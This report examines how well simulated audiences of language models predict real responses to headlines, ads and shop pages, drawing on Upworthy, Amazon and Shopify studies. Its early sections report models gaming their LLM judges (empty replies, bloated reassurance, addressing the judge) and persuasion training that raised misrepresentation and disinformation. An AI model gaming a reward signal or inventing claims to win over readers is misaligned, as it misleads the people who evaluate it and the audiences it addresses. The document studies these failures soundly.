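On other tasks in *ODYSSIM*, the judge subtracted points for each mistake it found. The model learned to give nearly empty replies, such as "I'm fine", because they contained nothing to mark down. It stopped doing this after the researchers changed the scoring and added rewards for matching the length and wording of real replies.

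In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) got the opposite result from a judge that rewarded completeness. They trained a small model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge compared each attempt with the line a person had written, and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the same information. During training, the average score rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 if the model could reason before replying.

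The replies meanwhile became less human. Gandhi and colleagues tracked the log-probability that the model gave to the real human lines, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction. It fell from −3.56 to −4.4 when the model was trained against the judge without reasoning, and to −10.2 with reasoning. Two people compared the model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5% of the time, but never preferred a reply from either model trained against the judge. Those replies were long and over-accommodating, with needless reassurance and side issues. Training the model directly on the human lines, with no judge, raised the win rate to 47%. Adding reasoning to that method brought it to just under 50%, about what a perfect imitation would score.

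The judge had looked acceptable before training. Gandhi and colleagues had dropped two other measures for agreeing poorly with human ratings. On the two they kept, Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, correlated above 0.5 with people on 50 examples, and the small judge correlated above 0.5 with Claude. Such a check covers ordinary replies, but training soon produced unusual ones. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some tricks and led to new ones.

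The same tricks worked less well on Claude, which the researchers had not trained against, so Claude did not share all of their judge's errors. A second judge that plays no part in the selection can therefore expose some of the first judge's errors, but not the ones they share.

### Moloch's Bargain

The judges in those experiments rewarded clumsy text that a person would reject at once. A simulated audience may also reward text that real people would choose but shouldn't trust, which is more worrying. El and Zou examined this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and post about news events, and a panel of twenty personas chose between rival messages.

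One training method kept whichever message most of the panel preferred and trained the model to imitate it. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the panel's written thoughts. Models trained with text feedback won between 50.5% and 57.5% of simulated contests against their untrained versions. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for various kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after text feedback.

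| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were prompted to stay truthful. In one case a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product listing named no material. In another it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the bottom row. Llama's rate in that row fell.

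The results also depended on who was in the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the training with personas made from demographic profiles instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, on average by 18% and 19% of their starting rates. Campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. At least some of the harms therefore came from the preferences of one set of personas, not from competition itself.

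El and Zou tested one of the six trained model-task combinations with human participants, who saw pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it had won in simulation. This is good evidence that a modest gain with a simulated audience can carry over to real readers' stated preferences.

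The 6.2-point gain is not evidence that the readers rewarded deception. Training raised Llama's rate of flagged sales messages by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading description turned a loss into a win, that would account for only 0.3 points of the gain. Nearly all of it must have come from something else, perhaps including vague praise that GPT-4o wouldn't flag. The participants also had nothing at stake. A real buyer might know the product, read reviews or return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalize made-up claims in a way that simulated ones don't.

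No one tested the campaign messages or news posts on people. Those results show what a model learns to write when GPT-4o-mini simulates the voters. Real voters might reward the same messages, which would tempt campaigns to be dishonest, or they might not, which would leave campaigns with messages that are both dishonest and ineffective. A campaign can't learn which is true from its simulated panel.

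### Why training finds more flaws than selection

Best-of-N can only choose from what the generator already writes. If a fraction p of the generator's headlines contain some flaw, the chance that the winner of N contains it is at most N × p, however highly the panel scores headlines with that flaw. With N at 1,000, a flaw that appears in one in a billion headlines will reach at most one in a million of the charity's emails. Most of the remarks to the judge in *ODYSSIM* are probably rare flaws like this one, since a model asked for a fundraising headline has little reason to add that the headline deserves full marks.

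Training the generator on winning headlines changes p itself. Suppose a flaw appears in one headline in a million, and a headline with the flaw always beats one without it. If the generator is repeatedly trained to imitate perfectly the better of two headlines, the flaw's frequency nearly doubles each round while it is rare. The flaw appears in about one headline in 1,000 after ten rounds and in 65% of them after twenty. The trained generator then has a 65% chance of producing the flaw each time it writes a single headline. Without training, the charity would have to select the best of 1,048,576 candidates for every email to get the same result.

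Real training imitates imperfectly, and it still has to come across a flaw before it can reward it, but it gets many more chances to do so than best-of-N. Each specialist model in *ODYSSIM* trained for at least 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight attempts at each, or over 100,000 attempts. What the model learns from one prompt also carries over to others, while best-of-N starts afresh with every appeal. Training can also reach a rare flaw gradually. A generator that almost never invents a deadline may often write "give soon". If the panel rewards that, "give today" becomes more common, and then "your gift must arrive by midnight" is no longer rare.

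None of these studies ran best-of-N against the same simulated audience, so nobody has measured how much safer selection is in this setting. The protection also applies only to rare flaws, because selection finds common ones immediately. The wordiness, pushiness and question marks that some judges favour are common in ordinary model output.

Staff can also lose the protection without training anything, if the charity's brief includes headlines that the panel picked in earlier years. The generator will imitate those headlines, the panel will pick the most extreme imitations, and those will go into the next year's brief. This is the same loop, only slower. Staff can avoid it by including headlines that did well with real supporters instead.

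## Predicted and real clicks on headlines

Most of what researchers know about simulated readers and real clicks on headlines comes from one public archive. Upworthy, an American media site, tested rival headlines and pictures for its articles by showing them to visitors, and its editors then chose which to publish. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released records of all 32,487 tests the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015.

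### What the archive records

Each test compared several versions of the preview for one article. When a visitor loaded a page, the site's software picked a version at random. For every version, the archive lists the headline, a code for the picture, how many visitors got it and how many clicked. It doesn't include the pictures or any data about individual visitors. Some previews were at the bottom of a page, so some visitors never scrolled far enough to see them.

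In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) calculate that the average test had 4.6 versions, and the average version had 3,569 views and 54 clicks, a click rate of 1.5%. At that sample size, two equally good headlines would typically finish about 0.2 percentage points apart by luck, so the observed winner isn't always the best headline. The editors also watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, which probably made lucky winners more common.

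In a 2024 correction, the archive's creators warned that randomization had probably failed in tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, which could affect 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. The site's software still chose versions at random, but a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, was probably showing everyone the same version until the copy expired, and then showing everyone another. Versions of a headline would therefore have run at different times, so a difference in clicks could come from who was visiting at the time rather than from the headline. Matias (2024) recounts that an outside researcher noticed the fault because versions in the same test had suspiciously unequal numbers of views. Seven teams that had published causal research on the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

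Jung and An left out the faulty period. Maiorano included it in his main analysis, then checked whether his results held without it.

### Asking a model and training it on clicks

People also find it hard to pick the winning headline. Ye and colleagues showed students pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which was catchier. The students were right 45.2% of the time in one survey and 51.6% in another, neither distinguishable from guessing. On whole tests, GPT-4 picked the winner 38% to 40% of the time, slightly better than the 33% expected by chance.

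Jung and An gave their models an easier version of the task. They compared only headlines from the same test that had run with the same picture and opening paragraph. Among the pairs whose click rates differed significantly, they took the one from each test with the strongest evidence of a difference. Models could learn from tests created before October 2014, and the researchers scored them on 2,892 pairs from later tests. About two-thirds of those later tests had a pair that qualified.

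| Judge | Picked the headline with more clicks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier using words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar past pairs and their winners | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier using sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

(Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning.)

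To train the 8B model, Jung and An showed it up to eight headlines from one test, each labelled with a letter, and asked which one readers had clicked most. They adjusted the model until the probabilities it gave the letters matched each headline's share of the clicks. They also tried a method that scores each headline alone, which would work better for choosing among a thousand headlines. This method fits the numbers of views and clicks directly, with a separate term for the article's appeal, so that a headline doesn't score higher just because its story was popular. It reached 87.4%, but the 0.9-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance (95% interval −0.2 to 2.0).

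The jump from 53.7% to 86.5% overstates what training adds for someone who could prompt a better model, because the 8B model that Jung and An prompted was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Opus 5.5 is a fairer comparison, and the trained model still beats it by 14 points. More reasoning and a majority of five votes barely helped Opus, which reached 73.7% with them on a subset of 600 pairs.

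When the researchers left the small 8B model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal activations, the classifier was right 81.3% of the time. The model already represented many of the differences that drive clicks, but asking it a question did not reveal them.

The models might have memorized winning headlines, because the archive is public and Upworthy published only the winners. Jung and An gave the 8B model the first half of each of 600 headlines. It completed only one headline exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. They did not run this check on the Claude models, and any memory of winners would have raised those models' scores.

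The training needs many tests. The 8B model scored 86.5% when trained on all 7,537 sets of headlines from the training period, 84.5% with half of them, and 77.8% with a quarter. A charity running one test a month would need 157 years to collect the 1,884 sets in that quarter. The simple classifier on sentence embeddings scored 73.6% with the same share of the data, so a small organisation loses less by using the simpler method.

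### Question marks

One held-out pair came from a story about mental illness in comics. The headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%. The other headline, "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", had a rate of 0.27%. Opus and the untrained 8B model both picked the Batman headline, while the trained model picked the one with the higher click rate.

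Jung and An chose this example by a rule that favoured pairs where only the loser had a question mark, but the pattern holds across the 2,892 pairs. Having a question mark had a correlation of −0.174 with winning and −0.176 with being picked by the trained model. The correlation was also negative for Opus's picks, but less than half as strong (−0.072), and it was positive for the untrained 8B model's picks (+0.075). When the researchers asked the untrained model which headline had the higher click rate, rather than which it would click, the correlation rose to +0.101.

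Sonnet 5.5, the smaller Haiku 5.5 and a chat version of Qwen3 8B also largely missed the penalty. Their correlations ranged from −0.061 to +0.061, compared with −0.185 for real clicks on the same pairs. These models come from two companies, so combining them in one panel probably wouldn't remove the error.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, left out the faulty period and found 417 tests in which one of the two most-viewed headlines was a question and the other was not. The questions had click rates 0.116 percentage points lower on average. GPT-4o-mini predicted a drop only 39% as large. If the charity's supporters reacted as Upworthy's visitors did, the charity would get 58 fewer clicks from a list of 50,000 by using a question. That is more than the 49 clicks its weak panel (ρ = 0.3) gained by choosing the best of 1,000 headlines.

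Selecting the best of N headlines also makes the bias worse than it looks when headlines are compared in pairs. Suppose a tenth of the charity's headlines are questions, and the panel overrates them by half a standard deviation of its scores. Questions would then make up about 18% of the winners when N is 10, and about a third when N is 1,000.

Models asked to pick the winning headline misjudge length as well as question marks. In the real results, longer headlines won slightly more often (a correlation of +0.112), but Sonnet's picks favoured them about twice as strongly (+0.222). These correlations show what readers and models favour, but not why readers clicked. For example, a question mark may simply come with vaguer or more teasing wording.

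Sonnet, Haiku and the chat version of Qwen all predicted winners less accurately when asked which headline they would click themselves than when asked which got the higher click rate. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Sonnet and 10.3 for Haiku. A charity using a prompted model should therefore ask it to forecast what readers will do rather than to pretend to be a reader. Even when asked to forecast, Sonnet predicted the same winner only 72% of the time after the researchers swapped the order of the two headlines.

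### News, watch time and likes

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other datasets. The news data are lists of articles that Microsoft News showed to a reader who clicked one of them. The watch-time data pair two short videos shown to the same person on the same day, and the judge has to pick the one the person watched for longer. For likes, the judge has to decide whether a video is in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. In the table, the asked model is Sonnet 5.5 and the trained model is Qwen3 8B, which the researchers trained separately on each behaviour.

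| Behaviour and information given | Guessing | Asked | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| News clicks, headlines only | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News clicks, with the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Watch time, captions only | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, with the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes, with title and descriptions of frames | 50% | 58.0% | 78.0% |

Training gave a clear advantage only for likes. For news, telling the model what the reader had clicked before helped far more than training, and the two models did equally well once both had that history. Captions alone were a poor guide to watch time. Adding the viewer's history helped Sonnet but not the trained model, perhaps because training had not taught it to use that history.

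A reader's history is also less useful to the charity than the news result suggests, because the charity sends everyone the same headline. When Jung and An had Sonnet predict which article was most popular with all readers, giving it one reader's history did not improve its accuracy (30.4% with the history and 30.7% without).

The Upworthy result is the best guide to the charity's problem because the article stayed the same and only the wording changed. In the news and likes data, the items differ in subject, and a recommendation system influenced who saw them. A model trained on such data may learn how the system chose what to show people, not just what they like.

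### Ten personas against one generic reader

Maiorano tested his persona panel, described at the start of the report, on Upworthy tests that met two criteria. Every headline had to have at least 3,000 views, and the winner's click rate had to be significantly higher than each rival's, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Of the 190 tests that qualified, 188 had complete scores from both models he used.

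He measured ranking accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is the share of headline pairs in a test that are in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one averages 0, and tied scores pull the figure towards 0.

| Model and measure | Ten personas | Generic reader | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, picked the winner | 42.0% | 61.7% | 19.7 points (10.6 to 28.7) |
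| GPT-4.1, Kendall's τ | 0.088 | 0.345 | 0.257 (0.119 to 0.391) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, picked the winner | 39.1% | 54.8% | 15.7 points (7.1 to 24.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kendall's τ | 0.082 | 0.336 | 0.222 (0.061 to 0.385) |

The panel may have ranked headlines no better than chance. The 95% interval for its τ with GPT-4.1 includes zero (−0.026 to 0.200). Its picks captured 47% of the gap between the worst and best click rates in a test, compared with 65% for the generic reader. A random choice between two headlines captures 50% on average.

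In 51 of the 188 tests, Gemini's generic reader gave every headline the same average score, even after thirty draws per headline, so it produced no ranking. The difference in τ for Gemini therefore comes from only 136 tests.

Without the tests from the faulty period, the generic reader still picked more winners, by 22.4 points with GPT-4.1 and 11.4 with Gemini. Its lead in τ also persisted with GPT-4.1, but with Gemini it shrank to 0.157, and the interval (−0.030 to 0.346) now included zero.

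Maiorano did not establish why the personas did worse. One possible reason is that personas written to be wary of hype may reproduce what people say about clickbait rather than how they respond to it. At least five of the ten fit this description, including one with little tolerance for clickbait and another who avoids headlines that feel like tricks. Upworthy was famous for such headlines, and its visitors clicked on them. For example, the panel missed the winner "Bookmark This For When You're Sad And Instantly Be 100 Times Happier", which the generic reader found.

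If so, personas based on real clicks should do better, and a little evidence suggests they can. Jung and An tested eight personas that Sonnet had written after seeing which headlines won past tests, and used 800 past pairs to set each persona's weight. This panel was right on 71.0% of the 600-pair subset, about the same as Opus without personas (70.2%).

Personas also did better in Maiorano's Reddit data, where people had posted the same image several times under different titles. The panel picked the best title 40.3% of the time and the generic reader 30.2%. But Maiorano doesn't treat this as a clear reversal, because the outcome was the share of positive votes, the posts went up at different times, and he could not document how the 600 sets of titles had been chosen from a larger number. By a measure closely related to τ, neither method ranked the titles better than chance.

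Maiorano's other cautions apply to the main result. He tested one fixed panel and one wording of each prompt, on tests selected for having a clear winner. The prompts described someone on social media in 2014, while the clicks came from visitors to Upworthy's own site, who also saw a picture that the models weren't given. The pictures could differ between headlines in the same test, so they may explain some of the differences in clicks. He has a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to advertising copy, though a result that favours the simpler prompt doesn't obviously serve that interest.

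### From ranking accuracy to extra clicks

The charity has to convert these results into ρ before using them in the selection formula. When there are no ties, τ is twice the pair accuracy minus one, so a judge that orders 75% of pairs correctly has a τ of 0.5.

Now take two headlines at random and look at the difference in their simulated scores and the difference in their real responses. The judge orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. If scores and responses are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the differences are too, and the chance that they have opposite signs is arccos(ρ)/π. That chance is one half when ρ is 0 and zero when ρ is 1. Subtracting the share of wrongly ordered pairs from the share of rightly ordered ones gives τ = 1 − 2·arccos(ρ)/π, which rearranges to

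ρ = sin(πτ/2)

Multiplying ρ by e(1,000), which is 3.24, then gives the expected gain from choosing the best of 1,000 headlines.

| Judge | τ | Implied ρ | Gain at N = 1,000, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1, ten personas | 0.088 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1, generic reader | 0.345 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 0.44 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
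| Qwen3 8B, trained on clicks | 0.73 | 0.91 | 3.0 |

In the charity's pool, where one standard deviation is worth 50 clicks on the full list, selecting with the ten personas would bring in about 22 extra clicks and selecting with the generic reader about 84. These estimates are very uncertain, since Maiorano's intervals for τ correspond to gains of −0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations for the personas and 1.2 to 2.1 for the generic reader. Small differences between the GPT-4.1 rows and the other three also mean little, because the two groups come from different sets of tests.

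### Why the real gain would probably be smaller

Both studies chose tests or pairs with clear differences, which are easier to get right. Even among Jung and An's pairs, Opus was right 77.5% of the time in the third with the largest gaps in click rate and 67.3% in the third with the smallest. The pairs excluded headlines with no significant difference, and a pool of 1,000 would contain many of these.

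Jung and An's trained 8B model picked the most-clicked headline from complete sets, usually of about four, 46.1% of the time, against 25.1% for guessing. In the normal model, a judge choosing among four headlines would need a ρ of about 0.5 to do that well, far below the 0.91 implied by the selected pairs. The lower figure is too low, because some of the observed winners won by chance, which no judge can predict. The model's true ρ on ordinary Upworthy headlines is probably between the two, which would put its gain at N = 1,000 between 1.6 and 3.0 standard deviations.

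The charity's headlines would also be more alike than Upworthy's, which editors wrote by hand, and ρ is lower when headlines are nearly identical. If real appeal varied half as much as in Maiorano's tests and the judge's errors stayed the same size, the generic reader's ρ would fall from 0.52 to 0.29, and its gain from 1.7 standard deviations to 0.9. Each standard deviation would also correspond to half as many clicks, so the charity would get just over a quarter of the extra clicks implied by the table.

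The largest set in Jung and An's data had 17 headlines. On average, the best of 17 is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. The archive results don't show how a judge behaves among headlines it scores as highly as the best of 1,000, and a flaw as rare as the invented deadline would hardly affect its pair accuracy.

Machine-written headlines add a further risk, because a generator can produce wording that no Upworthy editor would have submitted. The trained models' results on unfamiliar formats are somewhat reassuring. When Jung and An removed every pair containing a question mark from the training data, a model trained to predict click rates was just as accurate on question headlines as before. Removing headlines with digits lowered accuracy by about two points, which could be chance. But people wrote those headlines too, and nobody had selected them for scoring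 highly with the model. Jung and An say that a simulator trained on behaviour could serve as a reward model for generated text, but they call that use "untested".

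## Simulated and real A/B tests in shops and marketing

Upworthy tested headlines and pictures, but online shops also test banners, page layouts and search filters. To predict these results, a simulator may have to judge images or even use the shop. Researchers at several companies have compared such simulators with real tests, and many report that the simulators predict the better version 70% to 80% of the time. Those figures mean little unless we know how often a simple guess would be right. They also mostly concern one change at a time, whereas best-of-N has to choose among many.

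### How a simulated test runs

A simulated A/B test usually starts from customer records. SimGym, a system built by the e-commerce company Shopify, sorts past visits to a shop into five groups by features such as time spent, products viewed and order value. A language model turns these records into buyer profiles, which describe how price-sensitive a shopper is, how much they browse, and how much they care about luxury, durability or ethical sourcing. Each agent gets a profile and a type of product to look for, such as chairs.

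The agent then opens one version of the shop in a web browser. In *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a screenshot, a list of the page's buttons and links, and a log of its earlier actions, and picks the next action. In one example, an agent with expensive tastes was shopping for a collectible figure. It passed over those priced at $4 to $7 and put a $33 crystal dragon in its cart. Finally, the software compares the share of agents that added something to their carts in each version. If 10% did so in the old version and 12% in the new one, the predicted effect is a rise of two percentage points.

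Hut and Masoero's simulation is simpler because its agents only say whether they would click a banner. They modelled each agent on a real customer from the original test and showed it both banners in random order. A model can judge each banner with no memory of the other, which a real customer can't do. Using the same agents for both banners removes chance differences between two groups, and it cut the standard error by a factor of about 2.4.

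### What a score of 0.70 is worth

With 1,000 agents per test, the Amazon simulation predicted the measured direction of the effect in 70% of 67 marketing tests. Always predicting that the new version would do better would have been right in 57%, so the simulation got about nine more tests right. The simulation also tended to predict positive effects, which raised its score without showing that it could tell good banners from bad ones.

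Most effects in the real tests were small, so chance decided whether some of them measured as positive or negative. Hut and Masoero estimate that if Amazon repeated each test, the repeat would agree with the original 69% of the time. The simulation matched the original about as often. But the 95% interval around the simulation's score runs from about 58% to 80%, so its true accuracy could be barely better than always guessing "positive".

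A repeat is not quite the upper limit, because it has bad luck of its own. If every test has the same probability a of showing the true direction, two runs agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 0.69 when a is 0.81, so a simulator that knew every true direction would score 81%. It would score less if some tests are more reliable than others. For example, if 38% of tests always show the true direction and the rest are coin flips, repeats still agree 69% of the time, but that simulator would score only 69%. On this benchmark, then, an uninformed guess scores 57% and a perfect simulator would score somewhere between 69% and 81%. Sixty-seven tests are too few to place a simulator reliably within such a narrow range.

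The simulation did less well on other measures. One compares the simulated probability that an effect is positive with the probability from the real test. The simulation scored 0.70, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.75. When the researchers sorted results into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the simulation matched the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The predicted effects were also far too large, with an average error several times the median real effect. Hut and Masoero call this "behavioral amplification", meaning that a model given a persona and asked to choose reacts more strongly to a difference between banners than customers do.

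### Too few agents, or the wrong model

Hut and Masoero divide a simulation's error into two parts. Let the full simulated effect be what the simulator would predict if it ran for every customer in the test. Then

simulated effect − true effect = (full simulated effect − true effect) + (simulated effect − full simulated effect)

The first part is the approximation error, which comes from the model and the profiles. The second is the subsampling error, which comes from running only some of the agents. Suppose a banner actually raises the click rate by 0.1 percentage points, the simulator would predict 0.9 points if run on all customers, and a sample of 1,000 agents gives 1.2. The approximation error is 0.8 points and the subsampling error is 0.3. Quadrupling the number of agents would typically halve the subsampling error and leave the approximation error unchanged.

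To reduce the approximation error, Hut and Masoero calibrated the simulator on what customers did before each test began. They left this behaviour out of the profiles, had the agents predict it, and fitted a curve that maps the predictions to the real outcomes. They then applied the curve to the agents' responses during the test. On 16 tests, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, so the typical error shrank about ninefold.

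Much of that improvement could come from making every prediction smaller. If a banner raises clicks by 1% and the simulator predicts 9.8%, the squared error is about 77. Predicting no effect would give a squared error of 1, also a 77-fold improvement, without any knowledge of the banner. Hut and Masoero don't compare their calibrated predictions with a forecast of zero.

This kind of calibration may not help the charity choose, either. If each agent answers yes or no, the curve has only two outputs, so it shrinks every headline's lead by the same factor and leaves the headlines in the same order. The curve also contains no information about reactions to a new banner, because every agent sees the old one during calibration. Calibration recovers real effects only under conditions that Persson sets out.

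### Agents that use the shop

An agent that behaves like a shopper may still be bad at predicting which page shoppers will prefer. *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, mostly tested behaviour. It sent 1,000 agents to Amazon's website, where half saw the usual list of search filters and half saw a shorter one. Amazon ran the same comparison on two million customers. The agents used filters and made purchases at rates the researchers considered similar to customers', but took about 6 actions per visit, compared with 16 for real customers.

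The agents made more purchases with the shorter list than with the usual one, 414 compared with 403, which matched the direction of the real test. Lu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but with 500 agents in each group, a standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.37, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a clear match on one test would be weak evidence, since a random guess would get the direction right half the time.

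The first SimGym study (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026, *SimGym*) compared predictions with real outcomes in 20 shops. It reports that the simulation got the direction of the change in add-to-cart rates right 69% of the time, averaged over two runs, with a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real changes. With only 20 shops, the 95% intervals run from about 47% to 85% for direction and from 0.28 to 0.84 for the correlation. The simulation may therefore have been no better than chance at predicting direction, although the correlation suggests that its predictions were somewhat informative.

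That study measured real changes by comparing customers' behaviour before and after shop owners switched to a new visual theme, not by running randomized tests. The researchers excluded shops where promotions, seasons, prices or new products could explain the difference, but they could only rule out causes they could detect. For example, an advertising campaign elsewhere might have brought in different visitors just as the theme changed.

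As Castelo and colleagues describe it, another analysis in the study compared two runs of the simulation with each other, not with real customers, so it doesn't measure accuracy. As the number of agents per shop rose from 50 to 700, the runs' agreement on direction rose from about 51% to 73%, and their correlation levelled off near 0.65. Even with 700 agents, the two runs disagreed about the direction in over a quarter of shops.

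The later study by Li and colleagues is stronger. It used real A/B tests of theme changes in 50 shops and gave the agents screenshots as well as text. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 77% of cases (95% interval 66% to 87%), and its results had a correlation of 0.55 (0.32 to 0.72) with the real ones. This is good evidence of some predictive ability, but Li and colleagues don't report the score for always guessing that the new theme would win, or estimate how often the real tests would give the same result if repeated. They also measured the outcome only on "skimmers", who made up 26% of all visits. Across the 50 shops, the change in skimmers' add-to-cart rate had a correlation of 0.75 with the change for all visitors.

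This time the researchers did compare results from different numbers of agents with those from real customers. Agreement on direction rose from 67% with 50 agents to 73% with 300, then barely changed up to 700. The correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.54 and also levelled off at 300. With 300 agents, most of the subsampling error had gone, and the rest of the error came from the model or from noise in the real tests. Enlarging the charity's panel has the same limit, because it doesn't correct errors that the personas share.

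### Profiles and questions

Real shopping records seem to make personas much more useful. When Li and colleagues removed the buyer profile and told agents only what to shop for and how to decide, agreement on direction fell from 77% to 44% and the correlation fell to 0.02. Maiorano invented his personas rather than deriving them from the site's visitors, and they made headline rankings worse.

Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) at Amazon found a similar pattern in another set of marketing tests, reported in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*. They built 935 personas from anonymized customer histories and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play each one and judge screenshots of the two versions. On 20 tests measuring subscriptions, the full personas predicted the direction of the real result 80% of the time, compared with 30% for personas reduced to demographics. On 20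 tests measuring clicks, the figures were 75% and 65%. Personas built from public shopping data did about as well as those built from Amazon's own, with 90% on subscriptions and 70% on clicks.

The wording of the question mattered just as much.

| What each persona did | Direction right, clicks | Direction right, subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Saw one version at a time, answered yes or no | 40% | 40% |
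| Saw one version at a time, rated it 1 to 10 | 40% | 45% |
| Saw both versions, answered yes or no for each | 45% | 80% |
| Saw both versions, rated each 1 to 10 | 75% | 80% |

Benomar and colleagues chose the last format because it did best on these tests, so its scores are subject to the optimizer's curse. If all four formats were no more accurate than chance, and their errors were independent, the best would still score a little over 60% on average on 20 tests. With Claude Opus 4.5, the same format scored 60% across all 40 tests, while the yes-or-no version of the side-by-side question scored 75%. Showing the models both versions together did help all three that the researchers tried.

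That is awkward for a charity with 1,000 headlines, which form 499,500 possible pairs. The charity could instead compare every headline with the same reference headline, which takes 1,000 comparisons per persona. It might also need fewer personas, because random samples of 100 did about as well as all 935 in the Amazon tests.

However, the charity's comparisons would probably be harder than Amazon's, because a charity can't remove the close calls from its pool. Benomar and colleagues began with more than 90 tests and kept the 40 with a clear enough result. They also had personas rate books, jokes and films, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the gap between two items' real ratings.

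### One company's bad and good results

Squoosh, a company that develops simulated shoppers, published two very different results in 2026. In the first, *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash pick the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots. The tests came from an agency's case library, where the new version had won 76% of the time, so always picking the new version would have looked quite accurate without helping anyone choose.

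To correct for this, Dooskin used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Gemini scored 0.14 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing with the same mix of answers and 1 is perfect. On the tests with statistically significant results, it scored 0.11, with an interval that included zero. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing did no better, getting 48.5% of their answers right on a set where half the winners were new versions.

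Raw accuracy can look good even when a judge does no better than a fixed rule. In a follow-up batch, Dooskin kept only the 33 tests on which the model's votes were unanimous. The model was right on 76% of them, but always picking the new version would have been right on 94%.

The second result is the most favourable any of these groups report. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) tested UX-1, a model Squoosh fine-tuned on records of people using websites. UX-1 simulated 1,000 shoppers on each version of a page and predicted whether the original would win, the new version would win, or the test would be inconclusive. It was right on 84% of 318 tests. The best of three general-purpose models scored 62%, and always predicting a win for the new version scored 43%. UX-1's published counts give a kappa of about 0.75.

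An advantage for a model trained on behaviour is consistent with Jung and An's results with headlines, but there are reasons to doubt that the true figure is as high as 84%. Pasula and colleagues work for the company, their tests are private, and they don't know how many of the tested sites were also in UX-1's training data. They also don't estimate how often the real tests would give the same result if rerun. A test that only just reaches significance would do so again only about half the time, and no simulator can predict that chance variation. If many of the tests were close, 84% would be suspiciously high. UX-1 needs a trial in which an outside group records the model's predictions before the real tests begin.

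### From one change to a thousand headlines

Even a simulator that always predicted the right direction could be useless for best-of-N. Suppose all 1,000 of the charity's headlines are better than last year's. A simulator that predicts only that each headline is an improvement is right every time, but it doesn't help the charity choose among them.

Correlations such as SimGym's are more informative because they depend on the size of each effect. If a correlation of 0.55 held among 1,000 headlines for the same appeal, picking the one with the highest simulated score would gain about 1.8 standard deviations of real response, or between 1.0 and 2.3 given the correlation's interval. But SimGym measured its correlation across 50 shops with one change each. Some of that correlation may come from predicting which shops were likely to gain from a redesign, which doesn't help in choosing among designs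 for one shop.

Predictions of direction are better suited to deciding what to test first. UX-1 predicted that the new version would win in 126 of the 318 tests, and it did win in 118 of them. A team that ran those tests first would have found most of the 137 winners with 40% of the tests, but would still have needed real customers to find out which winner was best. If it had skipped the remaining tests, it would have missed 19 winners. Hut and Masoero warn that such screening may discard changes that help customers a simulator models badly, such as infrequent shoppers. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real test and uses the predicted direction to make it more sensitive to an effect in that direction.

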